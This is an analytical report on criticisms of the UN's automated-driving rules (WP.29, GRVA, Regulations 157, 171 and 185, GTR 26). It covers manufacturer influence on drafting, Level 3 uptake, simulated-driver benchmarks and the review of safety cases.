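# Criticisms of the UN rules for automated driving (UNECE WP.29 and GRVA)

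## Who writes the UN rules, and do manufacturers have too much say?

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, known as WP.29 (short for Working Party 29), is the United Nations body that votes on international rules for motor vehicles. It sits in Geneva under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but any UN member can take part, and China, Japan, India and the United States all do. Its rules cover brakes, tyres, lights, emissions and, more recently, software that drives the car.

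Regulation 157, from 2020, covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive on motorways without supervision but can ask the driver to take over. Regulation 171 covers driver assistance, where the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises and stays responsible. The 2026 ADS rules, a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation (GTR), cover automated driving systems, which are hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active. WP.29 adopted these rules on 24 June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving.

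Safety groups, carmakers and academics all criticize these rules. The most basic complaint is that the companies that must obey the rules also help to write them.

### How a draft becomes law

WP.29 itself does little drafting. Chen (2025) describes the process in *From Carbon Emissions, Data Privacy, to Self-Driving*, a legal study of carmakers inside the forum. Six permanent working parties divide up the subjects, and GRVA covers automated, autonomous and connected vehicles. Informal groups and task forces under the working parties usually write the first drafts. An informal group sends its text to GRVA, which debates it, turns it into a formal document and passes it to WP.29 for a vote. GRVA works by consensus. What happens at the vote depends on which of two treaties the text falls under.

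The 1958 Agreement produces UN Regulations and relies on type approval, which means an authority must approve a vehicle model before anyone can sell it. Countries that apply a given UN Regulation recognise each other's approvals under it, so manufacturers need not repeat the tests in each market. A new regulation or amendment needs the votes of four-fifths of the contracting parties present and voting. The threshold used to be two-thirds, according to the European Parliament's *United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) 'Revised 1958 Agreement'*. According to *World Forum for the Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations*, in GlobalAutoRegs' public database of WP.29 papers, the EU could reach two-thirds with its own votes, and Australia, Malaysia, Russia and Japan proposed the higher threshold. An adopted text enters into force unless a blocking minority objects within six months, as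 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) explains.

The 1998 Agreement produces GTRs and has no system of mutual recognition. It can therefore accommodate self-certification, the American method, in which the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the standards and the regulator can act afterwards. UNECE's *Agreement Concerning the Establishing of Global Technical Regulations for Wheeled Vehicles* (1998) requires a consensus vote to establish a GTR. A country that votes in favour must put the GTR through its own rule-making process, but it can still decide whether the GTR suits its needs, and the GTR is not binding until a national government adopts it. Canada, for example, has signed on to the new ADS framework and must now write domestic rules, according to Vorano's *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

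Any manufacturer influence over drafting matters most under the 1958 Agreement. EU law adopts UN Regulations either as requirements or as accepted alternatives to its own legislation, and most of the EU's technical rules for vehicle systems come from WP.29, according to *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes* (Mütze, 2024). A GTR still has to go through a national process, where objectors can make their case again.

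### Who votes, who attends and who supplies the text

Only governments can vote, not carmakers or safety charities. But the vote comes after the working party has reached consensus, and it can be a formality. When WP.29 voted on a minor 2025 amendment to Regulation 171, GlobalAutoRegs recorded that all 41 parties present voted in favour. This is only one amendment, but it is consistent with a process in which the real argument happens at lower levels, before the vote.

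Non-governmental organisations can also attend in a consultative role if the UN's Economic and Social Council has accredited them. According to Chen, between six and fifteen attend WP.29 sessions, and fewer attend the groups below it. The main industry bodies are OICA, the world federation of carmakers' associations, and CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers. Individual companies have no accreditation, but they can apply to the secretariat or come at a chair's invitation. Under the rules of procedure this is exceptional, but Chen found it to be routine in the informal groups.

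Fontaine (2026), in *Olivier FONTAINE, OICA Technical Director, speech at China Auto Forum 2026*, told Chinese manufacturers that those who take part in drafting the rules are "generally best positioned to influence their content". OICA's committees mirror WP.29's and include a counterpart to GRVA. Before each working party session, OICA gathers 15 to 35 experts to settle a common industry position. Fontaine said about 90% of OICA's activity concerns UN vehicle regulation. He also described WP.29 as neutral and its decisions as the product of broad consensus. That may well be true of the meetings, but manufacturers have already coordinated their position before they arrive.

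The charge that manufacturers have too much say is best supported by their role in supplying draft text, and the drafting record of Regulation 157 is public. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists 70 documents for 2019. By a count of the named submitters, 18 came from the trade bodies OICA, CLEPA or both, and 25 from governments, the European Commission or Korea's vehicle testing institute. Most of the rest are the UN groups' own working drafts and reports. On 9 January, the two trade bodies submitted proposed definitions. Germany's consolidated draft of the whole regulation is dated 10 January, and a version "with OICA/CLEPA input" is dated 11 January. In June, the two bodies presented a paper to WP.29 on how to secure delivery of the regulation.

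The industry was heavily involved, though governments supplied more papers and Germany wrote the main draft. GlobalAutoRegs' list for 2020 shows the same pattern. France and Germany submitted joint testing protocols on 20 January, and within four days the industry had filed its own draft of the test annex and its own performance requirements. Japan, the UK and the Commission also submitted competing texts. On the 2019 list, vehicle inspection bodies and accident researchers appear only once, on data recording, and no group representing pedestrians, cyclists or consumers appears.

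The origins of the 2026 ADS rules look similar. An earlier informal group drew up the general safety requirements that later work built on, and *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes the resulting list as the consolidated view of member states and industry representatives. After the June 2026 vote, CLEPA wrote in *Shaping the standard* that its experts had "helped engineer" the framework through GRVA and its informal groups. A trade body has reasons to exaggerate its usefulness to its members, so the phrase is better evidence that suppliers took part than that they controlled the result. In the same statement, CLEPA complained that the data-recording requirements could force companies to keep too much data, so the suppliers evidently did not get everything they wanted.

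There is little research on this, and Chen's appears to be the only academic study devoted to carmakers' participation in WP.29. Chen counted 187 documents submitted by ten large manufacturers between 2007 and 2023. Submissions peaked at 41 in 2015, when BMW alone supplied 20, and were down to 4 in 2023. Chen concludes that informal groups have generally adopted company proposals and used them as the basis for rules. In 2019, for example, General Motors and Tesla jointly proposed changes to the draft regulation on software updates, and governments and OICA then built on their text.

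The study's limits matter here. It leaves out OICA, the industry's main channel, on the ground that UN accreditation obliges OICA to be more than a private lobby. Most of its cases concern emissions testing. It also assumes that more documents mean a closer relationship, although governments pushed back in some of its own cases. Japan, for example, challenged a BMW draft on emissions tests, and the group adopted the draft only after BMW had revised it. It would be more useful to trace each clause of a finished regulation back to whoever first proposed it, but nobody seems to have done this.

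### The dispute over Regulation 171

The sharpest public dispute over manufacturers' influence concerns driver assistance. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, is an observer on the task force that drafts Regulation 171. Since 2024 it has objected to extending the regulation to let drivers take their hands off the wheel and to let the car start manoeuvres, such as overtaking, that the driver has not asked for or confirmed.

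ETSC's *Drivers to be responsible for lane changes made by driver assistance systems* (2024) traces the second idea to AVERE, a body representing electric-vehicle makers including Tesla. In March 2024 the task force reviewed AVERE's proposal on what the rules call system-initiated manoeuvres. By July, according to ETSC, the proposal had become the basis of the official draft. One passage covered what the car should do if it steered into a cycle lane by mistake, from which ETSC inferred that the companies had urban and rural roads in mind as well as motorways.

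Oliver Carsten, a professor who studies how drivers interact with vehicles, represented ETSC in the group. On 6 September 2024, days before the meetings on the draft, he said that the industry was "putting enormous pressure" on the UN and on the British and EU governments. His remark is a participant's account of the work on driver assistance, so it isn't evidence of pressure over the ADS rules that WP.29 adopted almost two years later.

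ETSC's objections to the extensions would apply whoever wrote them. Mütze, its automation specialist, argues that because the law classes these systems as assistance, regulators do not require them to handle every situation on the roads where they operate, so the driver has to handle the rest. But Mütze also argues that people are poor at watching a machine for long periods, and get worse at it as the machine improves. Mütze cites a 2021 study by Dunn and colleagues in which drivers who were used to such systems were almost twice as likely to drive distracted with the system on as when driving manually. American crash investigators named over-reliance on Tesla's Autopilot as a cause of the crashes at Mountain View in 2018 and Delray Beach in 2019.

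Mütze also addresses a contrary study, which found that Autopilot users did not trust the system too much and attributed this to the system failing often enough to keep them alert. If that is right, drivers would supervise a more reliable system less well, and regulators could not solve this by requiring regular failures. Mütze proposes instead to put the same functions into automated systems such as those under Regulation 157, which the driver does not have to supervise.

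The industry's answer is a camera that would watch the driver and trigger a warning when attention lapsed. The driver could also stop a lane change before it began. The 02 series of amendments, which WP.29 adopted in June 2026, goes further. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it tightens the monitoring of inattentive drivers and adds requirements on whether a driver can control the car in complex situations. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, meaning audited procedures for safety from design through use on the road, and must report safety-critical events to the approval authority. ETSC's *UNECE talks could accelerate “Level 2++” driving in Europe* (2026) explains that a car may start its own manoeuvres on motorways with the driver's hands off the wheel, but elsewhere the driver's hands must stay on it.

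ETSC replies that a camera can check where drivers are looking but not whether they are paying attention. Its *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) makes the same objection to the final draft. The evidence supports this objection, but it also weakens the case for ETSC's own 2024 proposal that assistance systems should require hands on the wheel at all times. Mütze quotes the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, which reports that drivers with their hands on the wheel also failed to react to hazards they could see, because they expected the car to cope. Keeping hands on the wheel may help, but it does not solve the problem of inattention.

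Most of the evidence is also American and comes from systems built before Regulation 171, so it cannot show how cars with the newer monitoring will perform. Nobody has established a safety benefit. The IIHS president, David Harkey, has compared partial automation to power windows, a convenience with no clear effect on crashes.

According to the report excerpted in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), China's representative asked at GRVA's January 2026 session whether there was evidence that the earlier versions of Regulation 171 were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before extending them again. Norway, which unlike ETSC has a vote, raised a similar question. It also had reservations about the draft because, like ETSC, it thought the draft might bring assistance too close to automated driving.

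The task force's chair, from Russia, answered that each phase added new uses and was not meant to fix faults in the previous one. GRVA's chair said that the regulation, like any other, should improve safety, and that GRVA would welcome data from all delegations. Neither chair's answer included any evidence. GRVA adopted the draft at the same session.

The Commission recommended that the EU vote for it in June, as part of a package amending dozens of regulations. In its memorandum, the Commission says the package fits EU policy on safety, but the benefits it spells out are competitiveness, trade and technical progress. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) confirms the adoption. Days later, the FIA, the federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the ADS rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but warned that drivers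 can mistake hands-free assistance for self-driving.

### Telling expertise from capture

Regulators need the manufacturers. Drafters at WP.29 have to consider the best available technology and the costs and benefits of a rule, and Chen accepts that governments would struggle to do so without the companies that build the cars. Those companies can also fairly ask to be heard, since the rules bind them. These are good reasons to involve manufacturers in drafting, but weaker reasons to start from their draft, and no reason to go without a second opinion.

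A case from emissions testing shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell a technical correction from industry influence. BMW presented data showing that it could not meet a requirement in practice, and the informal group revised the requirement. BMW's engineers may have caught an unworkable rule, or a large company may have got a rule loosened to fit its products. The minutes would look much the same in either case, and only someone without a stake who repeated the measurements could tell which explanation was right.

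Independent checking is therefore the best sign to look for, and the two regulations differ on it. In January 2020 the Commission brought comments on the Regulation 157 draft from its own Joint Research Centre and from TRL, a transport research laboratory, while France and Germany wrote their own test protocols. This doesn't show that the tests were good, but it meant the industry's numbers were not the only ones available. On Regulation 171, two governments asked for safety evidence and were invited to submit some themselves.

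Written reasons would also help. For a GTR, the 1998 Agreement requires the working party to publish the data it considered and explain why it rejected the alternatives. That duty does not cover Regulation 171, which was made under the 1958 Agreement. The American regulator, NHTSA, went further before the 1998 Agreement took effect, setting out ways for the public to follow the drafting of GTRs and comment from the earliest stages.

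The broad charge that manufacturers control the UN rules goes too far on this evidence. Governments wrote much of Regulation 157, and suppliers are still complaining about parts of the ADS rules. The narrower charge about Regulation 171 is harder to dismiss. According to ETSC, an industry paper became the base text, and the regulation then came to permit more without any published evaluation of what it already allowed. This does not prove regulatory capture, since the governments that voted for it may have wanted the same thing as the carmakers. But manufacturers' expertise is a poor defence in this case, because China and Norway asked for evidence of safety and nobody produced it.

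## Was Regulation 157 too narrow, and did its tests measure safe driving?

Some critics thought Regulation 157 allowed too little automated driving to justify building a car for it, while others thought it was unsafe even within its limits. A more technical dispute concerns the simulated human driver used to help decide which crashes an automated car should have avoided.

### The original limits and the 2022 amendments

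*A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) summarises the original regulation as covering motorway driving below 60 km/h with no lane changes. The road had to exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In practice, the regulation covered traffic jams on motorways.

The drafters presented the speed limit as a first step. In the introduction to the amended regulation, they also mention how complex it is to evaluate such a system's safety. They don't explain why they chose 60 km/h, but the later conditions for going faster suggest a reason. A car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, which it performs by itself when the driver ignores a request to take over. A car that cannot change lanes has to stop in its lane, which is presumably much more dangerous in fast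 traffic than in a jam.

The 2022 amendments, in force since January 2023, raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and let cars and vans change lanes by themselves, for example to overtake. The lane-change rules are cautious. In general, the car must not make a vehicle approaching from behind brake harder than 3 m/s². If its sensors detect nothing behind, it must still assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond sensor range at 30 km/h over the speed limit or 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

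### Which cars used the rule

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot was the first Level 3 system to meet Regulation 157, according to FZD (2023), a vehicle engineering institute in Darmstadt. Level 3 is the industry's term for the kind of system the regulation covers. Drive Pilot could drive the car in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of motorway. Jost's *Mercedes-Benz offers first certified Level 3 automated driving option for production* gives the German launch price as €5,000 on the S-Class and €7,430 on the electric EQS. BMW later offered a similar system, Personal Pilot, on the 7 Series.

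Neither company appears to have published European sales of the option. The nearest figure is from the United States, where Regulation 157 does not apply. Fortune (2024) counted 65 equipped Mercedes cars available for sale in California, and corrected an earlier version of its story that misstated the number sold.

Both companies have now dropped the feature from these models. Mercedes told WardsAuto that the facelifted S-Class would get an advanced driver assistance system instead, and that it would work on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h). But according to a November 2026 report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), Mercedes' technology chief said the company would skip Level 3 and aim for Level 4, in which the car does not rely on the driver to take over. If this second-hand report is right, Mercedes may never use the 130 km/h that the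 amendments allow. Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW is not offering Level 3 on the facelifted 7 Series either, though it is still developing the technology.

### Was it the rule, the cost or the demand?

Regulation 157 did make it possible to approve cars with automated functions. An earlier German government evaluation, published by the Bundestag, found that no such cars were registered under Germany's own law, and the government knew of no applications for approval. The first approval came only after the UN had a technical standard.

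The 60 km/h limit certainly made the first product weak, but it can't explain why automated cars were still slower than the UN rule allowed after 2022. Mercedes-Benz won German approval for 95 km/h when the legal maximum was already 130 km/h, and said it hoped to reach 130 by the end of the decade. Kluckert, a state secretary at the German transport ministry, told a member of parliament that planned test drives on the A8 motorway could not go ahead because no car on the market was allowed to drive itself at 130 km/h.

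Mercedes also withdrew Drive Pilot in the United States, where Regulation 157 doesn't apply. The system worked there only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph, and cost $2,500 a year on top of the hardware, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. The comparison is imperfect because Mercedes was selling much the same system that it had developed for traffic jams in Germany, but it shows that the product could fail without Regulation 157.

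S&P Global (2026) blames a mixture of high cost, limited usefulness, weak demand and slow regulation. Its criticism of regulation is mostly about national governments, because each country has to write the expanded limits into its own law and only a few, such as Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany, have done so. It also reports that Joachim Post, BMW's head of research and development, said in March 2026 that there was not enough demand to make Level 3 profitable. Carmakers would probably rather blame weak demand than their own technology, so his explanation deserves some caution. Fortune (2021) reported that BMW had postponed Level 3 on its iX that year for safety reasons.

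Competition from driver assistance seems to me the most convincing part of the explanation, and the UN rules helped to create that competition. BMW's assistance system allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h for a fraction of what Personal Pilot cost, according to S&P Global, and the driver remains responsible. With Level 3, the manufacturer takes on the liability while the system is active. A company has little reason to choose Regulation 157 if it can sell most of the convenience without most of the liability. Mütze's proposal to move such functions into systems that drivers need not supervise faces the same problem, because manufacturers are moving towards supervised systems.

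### The case that it was unsafe

The opposite complaint came from Britain, where in October 2020 the government was considering whether to let ALKS cars drive themselves on motorways at up to 70 mph (113 km/h) from the following spring. Thatcham Research, a vehicle safety and repair centre, and the Association of British Insurers (ABI) objected in Thatcham Research's *Government urged to revise Automated Lane Keeping System plans* (2020). They said that ALKS met only 2 of the 12 principles for safe automated driving they had published in 2019. They wanted the government to class the technology as assisted driving or to wait until it improved.

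They described three situations in which they expected an ALKS car to do worse than an attentive driver:

- **Debris:** The car might not see an object on the road and would carry on at its set speed, where a person would change lanes. Debris caused 11 serious accidents on British motorways in 2019.
- **A pedestrian:** Someone gets out of a broken-down vehicle and strays into the lane. A person would slow down or move over, but the car has to stay in its lane. Pedestrians made up 23% of those killed or seriously injured on motorways that year.
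- **A closed lane:** The car might miss the red X that marks a closed lane. If it did see the sign, it could only stop underneath it. Cars driving in closed lanes caused 70 accidents in 2019.

Thatcham also argued that current sensors have a range of about 120 metres, which a car at 70 mph covers in about four seconds, while studies suggested that a driver needs more than 15 seconds to take over properly.

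This critique is much stronger against the British plan for 70 mph than against the 60 km/h that the UN had approved. Under firm braking of 5 m/s², well short of an emergency stop, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h and about 98 metres from 70 mph. If it can see 120 metres ahead, it has ample room at 60 km/h, but at 70 mph it has well under a second to recognise the hazard before braking. The comparison with a 15-second takeover is also weaker than it seems, because the regulation makes the car, not the driver, responsible for sudden hazards. The car must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle, a stationary person or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates.

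Thatcham was right about lane changes, however, and the 2022 amendments partly address the problem by requiring the ability to change lanes above 60 km/h. The pedestrian case is still not fully resolved. Up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a person who crosses in plain view at walking pace, but above that speed it need only "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision".

The government replied in April 2021 in the Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)*. It had received 186 responses, and 41% of respondents were worried about treating every ALKS car as automated by default, while 33% were not. Some of the worried respondents quoted Thatcham and the ABI, so the 41% is not wholly independent support for those two organisations. Many also doubted that practical tests could demonstrate overall safety, or complained that nobody would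 test the machine-learning components, though manufacturers thought the tests were adequate.

The government amended the tests it would use to decide whether a car counts as self-driving and set out a process for listing such cars, but it did not reclassify ALKS as assistance. In *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, the Vehicle Certification Agency still presumes that a car with a Regulation 157 approval covering the UK should qualify for the list. But it reviews each case for evidence that the car can follow British traffic rules and that the manufacturer has validated it in Britain, which should catch a car that cannot read a red X.

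Respondents commented most on the government's criterion that the car should avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid. They mainly objected that nobody could assess this objectively. Regulation 157 includes a simulation meant to make this assessment objective.

### How the preventable-collision test works

Under Regulation 157, an active system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation describes a skilled, attentive simulated driver as the standard for what is preventable. An assessor runs this driver through many versions of three situations: a car cuts in ahead, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals another vehicle (a cut-out), or the car ahead brakes. If the simulated driver crashes, the collision counts as unpreventable.

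Simulation is attractive because proving a car's safety by driving it is impractical. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that a car would need 6.62 billion test kilometres to show that it was about twice as safe as human drivers, judged by fatal accidents in Germany. The paper describes two driver models in the regulation. One came from Japan, where researchers measured trained drivers in emergency braking experiments. The other, the fuzzy safety model, starts braking gently as a risk develops.

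In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) describe the Japanese model as reacting once the time to collision falls below 2 seconds. After a 0.6-second delay, it brakes, with deceleration increasing at 12.65 m/s³ until it reaches 7.59 m/s².

If the automated car is doing 60 km/h and another car cuts in at a steady 40 km/h, the gap closes at 5.56 m/s.

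- During the delay, the gap shrinks by 3.3 m.
- The brakes take another 0.6 seconds to reach full force. The gap shrinks by a further 2.9 m, and the difference in speed falls to 3.28 m/s.
- At full braking, removing the remaining difference takes 3.28² / (2 × 7.59) = 0.7 m.

The simulated driver therefore needs about 6.9 m. If the other car cuts in 6 m ahead, the simulated driver crashes, and the collision counts as unpreventable.

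This calculation counts time from the cut-in, although a real driver might see the other car drifting over beforehand. It assumes the driver doesn't steer, and it ignores the slight slowing when the driver's foot leaves the accelerator, which would shorten the distance by half a metre at most.

But the automated car does not necessarily get away with the crash at 6 m. A separate clause requires it to avoid a slower car that cuts in at a steady speed, provided that the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is more than

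$$\frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s}$$

where $v_{rel}$ is the difference in speed. In this example the threshold is 0.81 seconds, or about 4.5 m. The two calculations may start their clocks at slightly different moments, but between roughly 4.5 m and 6.9 m the regulation demands more of the automated car than the simulated human could manage. The human model, by contrast, sits in an annex of guidance. It matters most in situations that the specific clauses do not cover, and there a weak model would excuse too much.

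### Testing the models on real traffic

De Gelder and Op den Camp wanted to know whether the regulation's simplified situations give the same results as real ones. They used drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles at six places on German motorways and picked out the more demanding events: 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of a leading car braking harder than 2 m/s².

Since the recordings contained no crashes or near-crashes, the researchers replayed each event with ten starting gaps, from 2 seconds down to 0.2 seconds. Besides the Japanese model and the fuzzy safety model, they tested a model based on the regulation's cut-in clause and one based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for keeping safe distances. A run failed if the cars collided, the time to collision dropped to 1 second, or avoiding a crash required nearly the hardest possible braking.

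| Situation (runs) | Driver model | Collisions | Time to collision too short | Braking need too high |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cut-in (3,620) | Cut-in clause | 349 | 2,249 | 2,481 |
| | Japanese model | 538 | 457 | 677 |
| | RSS | 266 | 157 | 329 |
| | Fuzzy safety | 387 | 205 | 476 |
| Cut-out (8,190) | Cut-in clause | 195 | 4,623 | 4,607 |
| | Japanese model | 65 | 1,219 | 366 |
| | RSS | 21 | 94 | 65 |
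| | Fuzzy safety | 23 | 91 | 65 |
| Leading car brakes (4,820) | Cut-in clause | 2,202 | 4,819 | 4,819 |
| | Japanese model | 1,303 | 3,221 | 2,482 |
| | RSS | 6 | 26 | 20 |
| | Fuzzy safety | 15 | 32 | 22 |

The models' results differ most when the leading car brakes. The Japanese model collided in 27% of those runs, and the fuzzy safety model in 0.3%. Both are supposed to represent a skilled and attentive driver, so the choice between them could decide whether a crash counts as preventable. De Gelder and Op den Camp explain that the Japanese model brakes too late because it does not factor in the leading car's deceleration. An attentive person would presumably react to the brake lights.

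These are not crash rates for real cars, and the researchers did not test an actual ALKS. Many of the runs start with a shorter gap than the regulation allows in normal driving. At 60 km/h, an ALKS car has to stay at least 1.6 seconds behind the vehicle in front, and from that distance it must avoid a collision even if the one in front brakes as hard as it can. The very short gaps are more relevant to the moments just after another vehicle cuts in.

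The researchers then replaced each recorded event with a simplified version and checked whether the same runs failed. For cut-ins, the regulation's approach assumes that the other car holds a constant speed, and adding its acceleration generally made the results more accurate. For braking, it describes the leading car by its starting speed, final speed and average deceleration. This usually did poorly, mainly because drivers passed the simplified version of events that they had failed in the recorded version. If the simulation is used to test an automated car, this is the dangerous kind of error because it hides failures. If it is used to test the human benchmark, the same error makes more crashes count as preventable, which makes the standard stricter.

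*Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) had already argued that the regulation leaves out parameters needed to represent real lane changes, and proposed a longer list. But de Gelder and Op den Camp acknowledge that every added parameter makes it harder to cover all the combinations and to estimate how common each one is. They recommend that manufacturers should have to justify their simplifications, which seems a reasonable compromise.

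They acknowledge that their study does not show how closely any of the four models matches a good human driver, and they call for research to establish a true baseline. Wang and colleagues add that the regulation's models only brake, although a good driver might also steer around the hazard. A benchmark based only on braking will therefore class some crashes as unavoidable when steering could have prevented them.

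How to measure what a competent driver can prevent was still an open question in 2025, when Op den Camp and de Gelder called it "an important research topic" in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*. They describe one approach, in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and rate them, and researchers use the ratings to set acceptable ranges for measures such as following distance. So far it is a proof of concept for following another car on a motorway. Extending it to other situations and to Europe's different driving cultures would take far more work, but the 2026 ADS rules already apply the same human benchmark well beyond the motorway.

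## Can regulators judge a manufacturer's safety evidence when the software keeps changing?

Regulation 157 could list the main situations a car had to handle because motorway driving involves fairly few. A driverless car in a city meets far more, and WP.29 did not try to write a test for each. Under the 2026 ADS rules, the manufacturer has to argue that its system is safe, and an authority has to decide whether the argument is convincing.

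The rules consist of UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26, which share a technical foundation. Regulation 185 is not in force yet and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the six-month period for objections began on 30 July, when the United Nations (2026) notified governments. Claims about how well authorities will apply it are therefore still predictions.

### From the audit to the road

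According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, Japan's representative, who co-chairs the drafting group, told WP.29 in March 2026 that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests. The EU's own regulation on fully automated vehicles, on EUR-Lex, explains that the systems are so complex that manufacturers' documentation has to supplement the tests. A fixed test reveals little about how a car would handle the many variations that nobody ran, and a company that knows the test in advance can tune its software to pass.

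The authority starts by auditing the company's safety management system rather than the car. Under draft guidance posted on GlobalAutoRegs, it checks the company's safety policy, who is responsible for safety, and whether the people making safety decisions have suitable qualifications and experience. The audit can reveal poor management, but a company that passes could still build a car that fails to detect a cyclist.

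Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and driving on real roads, and show that their simulations are credible. Amendments that GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) dates to two weeks before the vote require them to document the scope and limits of each set of simulation tools.

The safety case sets out the company's claims about safety, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence. A company might claim, for example, that its car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. It might argue that the car slows down beside parked cars and detects people early enough to stop, and offer simulations and track tests as evidence. An assessor can then look for weaknesses, such as detection tests done only in daylight. The case needs an independent review. The type approval authority then assesses it under Regulation 185, while a country may designate another assessor under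 the GTR (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

The assessor can also run confirmatory tests, which the GTR makes optional for each contracting party. Under draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor can choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive). Some tests can be virtual. A handful of tests might reveal that a car does not behave as its documents describe, but they cannot show how often it crashes.

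Once on the road, the car must record data about its automated driving, including images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. The manufacturer must promptly notify the authority of the most serious occurrences, follow up with short-term reports, and report periodically on broader trends.

### What American commenters objected to

NHTSA, the American regulator, asked the public about the draft GTR in its *Notice and Request for Comment* to help inform the US position. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, replied in February. So did the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) and AAMVA (2026), the association of officials who run motor vehicle departments. All three supported the idea of a safety case.

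The Alliance and Consumer Reports also agree that the draft had a central fault. An ADS must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, but the draft did not define how well such a driver performs or how a company should prove that its system does as well. Consumer Reports wants objective criteria that manufacturers and NHTSA can both apply. The Alliance wants researchers to develop measurable criteria, but until then it would rely on the GTR's other principle, the absence of unreasonable risk.

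That alternative is no easier to measure. Consumer Reports points out that American law already uses "unreasonable risk", and that NHTSA mostly determines it through its powers over defects and noncompliance. The Alliance's remedy would therefore delay much of the judgement until the cars are on the road. This fits self-certification, but it doesn't help anyone decide beforehand whether a car is safe enough.

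WP.29 kept the human benchmark. Later draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs calls it a "general concept" and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, without presuming that any approach is better. Regulation 157's simulated drivers produced very different results, which suggests that the choice of benchmark could matter a great deal. A company could choose whichever one suits its car, and the assessor would need to know enough to object. The drafting group has put the question on the agenda for its meeting of 7–11 December 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

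The Alliance also complains about the number of scenarios a company must test. It says that without a definition of "sufficient", manufacturers face an "infinite test space". The guidance does not give a number. In the spring, the European Commission proposed that assessors judge coverage by the operating environment, the behaviours the car needs, the types of scenario and the rules of the road, but acknowledged that none of these is enough alone. For tests of how the system hands over or stops, its proposal removed references to user numbers and statistical methods from the explanation of "sufficient", though another of its proposals encourages companies to show the calculations behind how they chose the number of participants. A fixed number would be easier to enforce but would be arbitrary for systems as different as a motorway pilot and a city taxi.

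The Alliance also disputes the requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". It calls this unachievable because sensors can be obscured, other people behave unpredictably and cars need distance to stop. The requirement covers only collisions the system causes, which answers part of the objection, since a car wouldn't breach it if another driver rammed it at a red light. But a car that hits a pedestrian it failed to detect because of a dirty sensor has arguably caused the collision, and the clause makes no exception for that.

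The late amendments did not soften the clause, but a proposed explanation on GlobalAutoRegs would make it more workable. A collision during the manufacturer's road tests or the confirmatory tests would not automatically fail the system. The company would have to find the root cause and, if the system contributed, show before approval that it had dealt with the problem. Collisions after sale would go through the monitoring process, which takes account of local law.

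It is only guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as a possible adoption date, perhaps two months after Regulation 185 takes effect. It also does little to address the Alliance's worry that a plaintiff in an American lawsuit could obtain a company's safety documents and measure them against an absolute rule.

### Who reviews the reviewer?

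The commenters differ most over who should check the safety case. The Alliance complains that the draft doesn't say whether the independent reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications the reviewer needs, or who is responsible if an approved system proves unsafe. The Alliance would allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers. Consumer Reports fears that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" and wants NHTSA to evaluate them itself or require independent experts to do so. AAMVA wants third-party review and public summaries that protect confidential information.

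The late amendments do not define independence either. This matters less under Regulation 185, because the approval authority has to assess the case whatever the internal reviewer concluded. Under American self-certification, an internal review could be the only one before sale. Consumer Reports has the stronger argument there, because although the Alliance is right that an outside reviewer still has to use judgement, that judgement would not be made by the company selling the car.

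Public summaries look easier to settle. The Alliance worries about trade secrets, but its own recommendations include redacted public versions "where appropriate".

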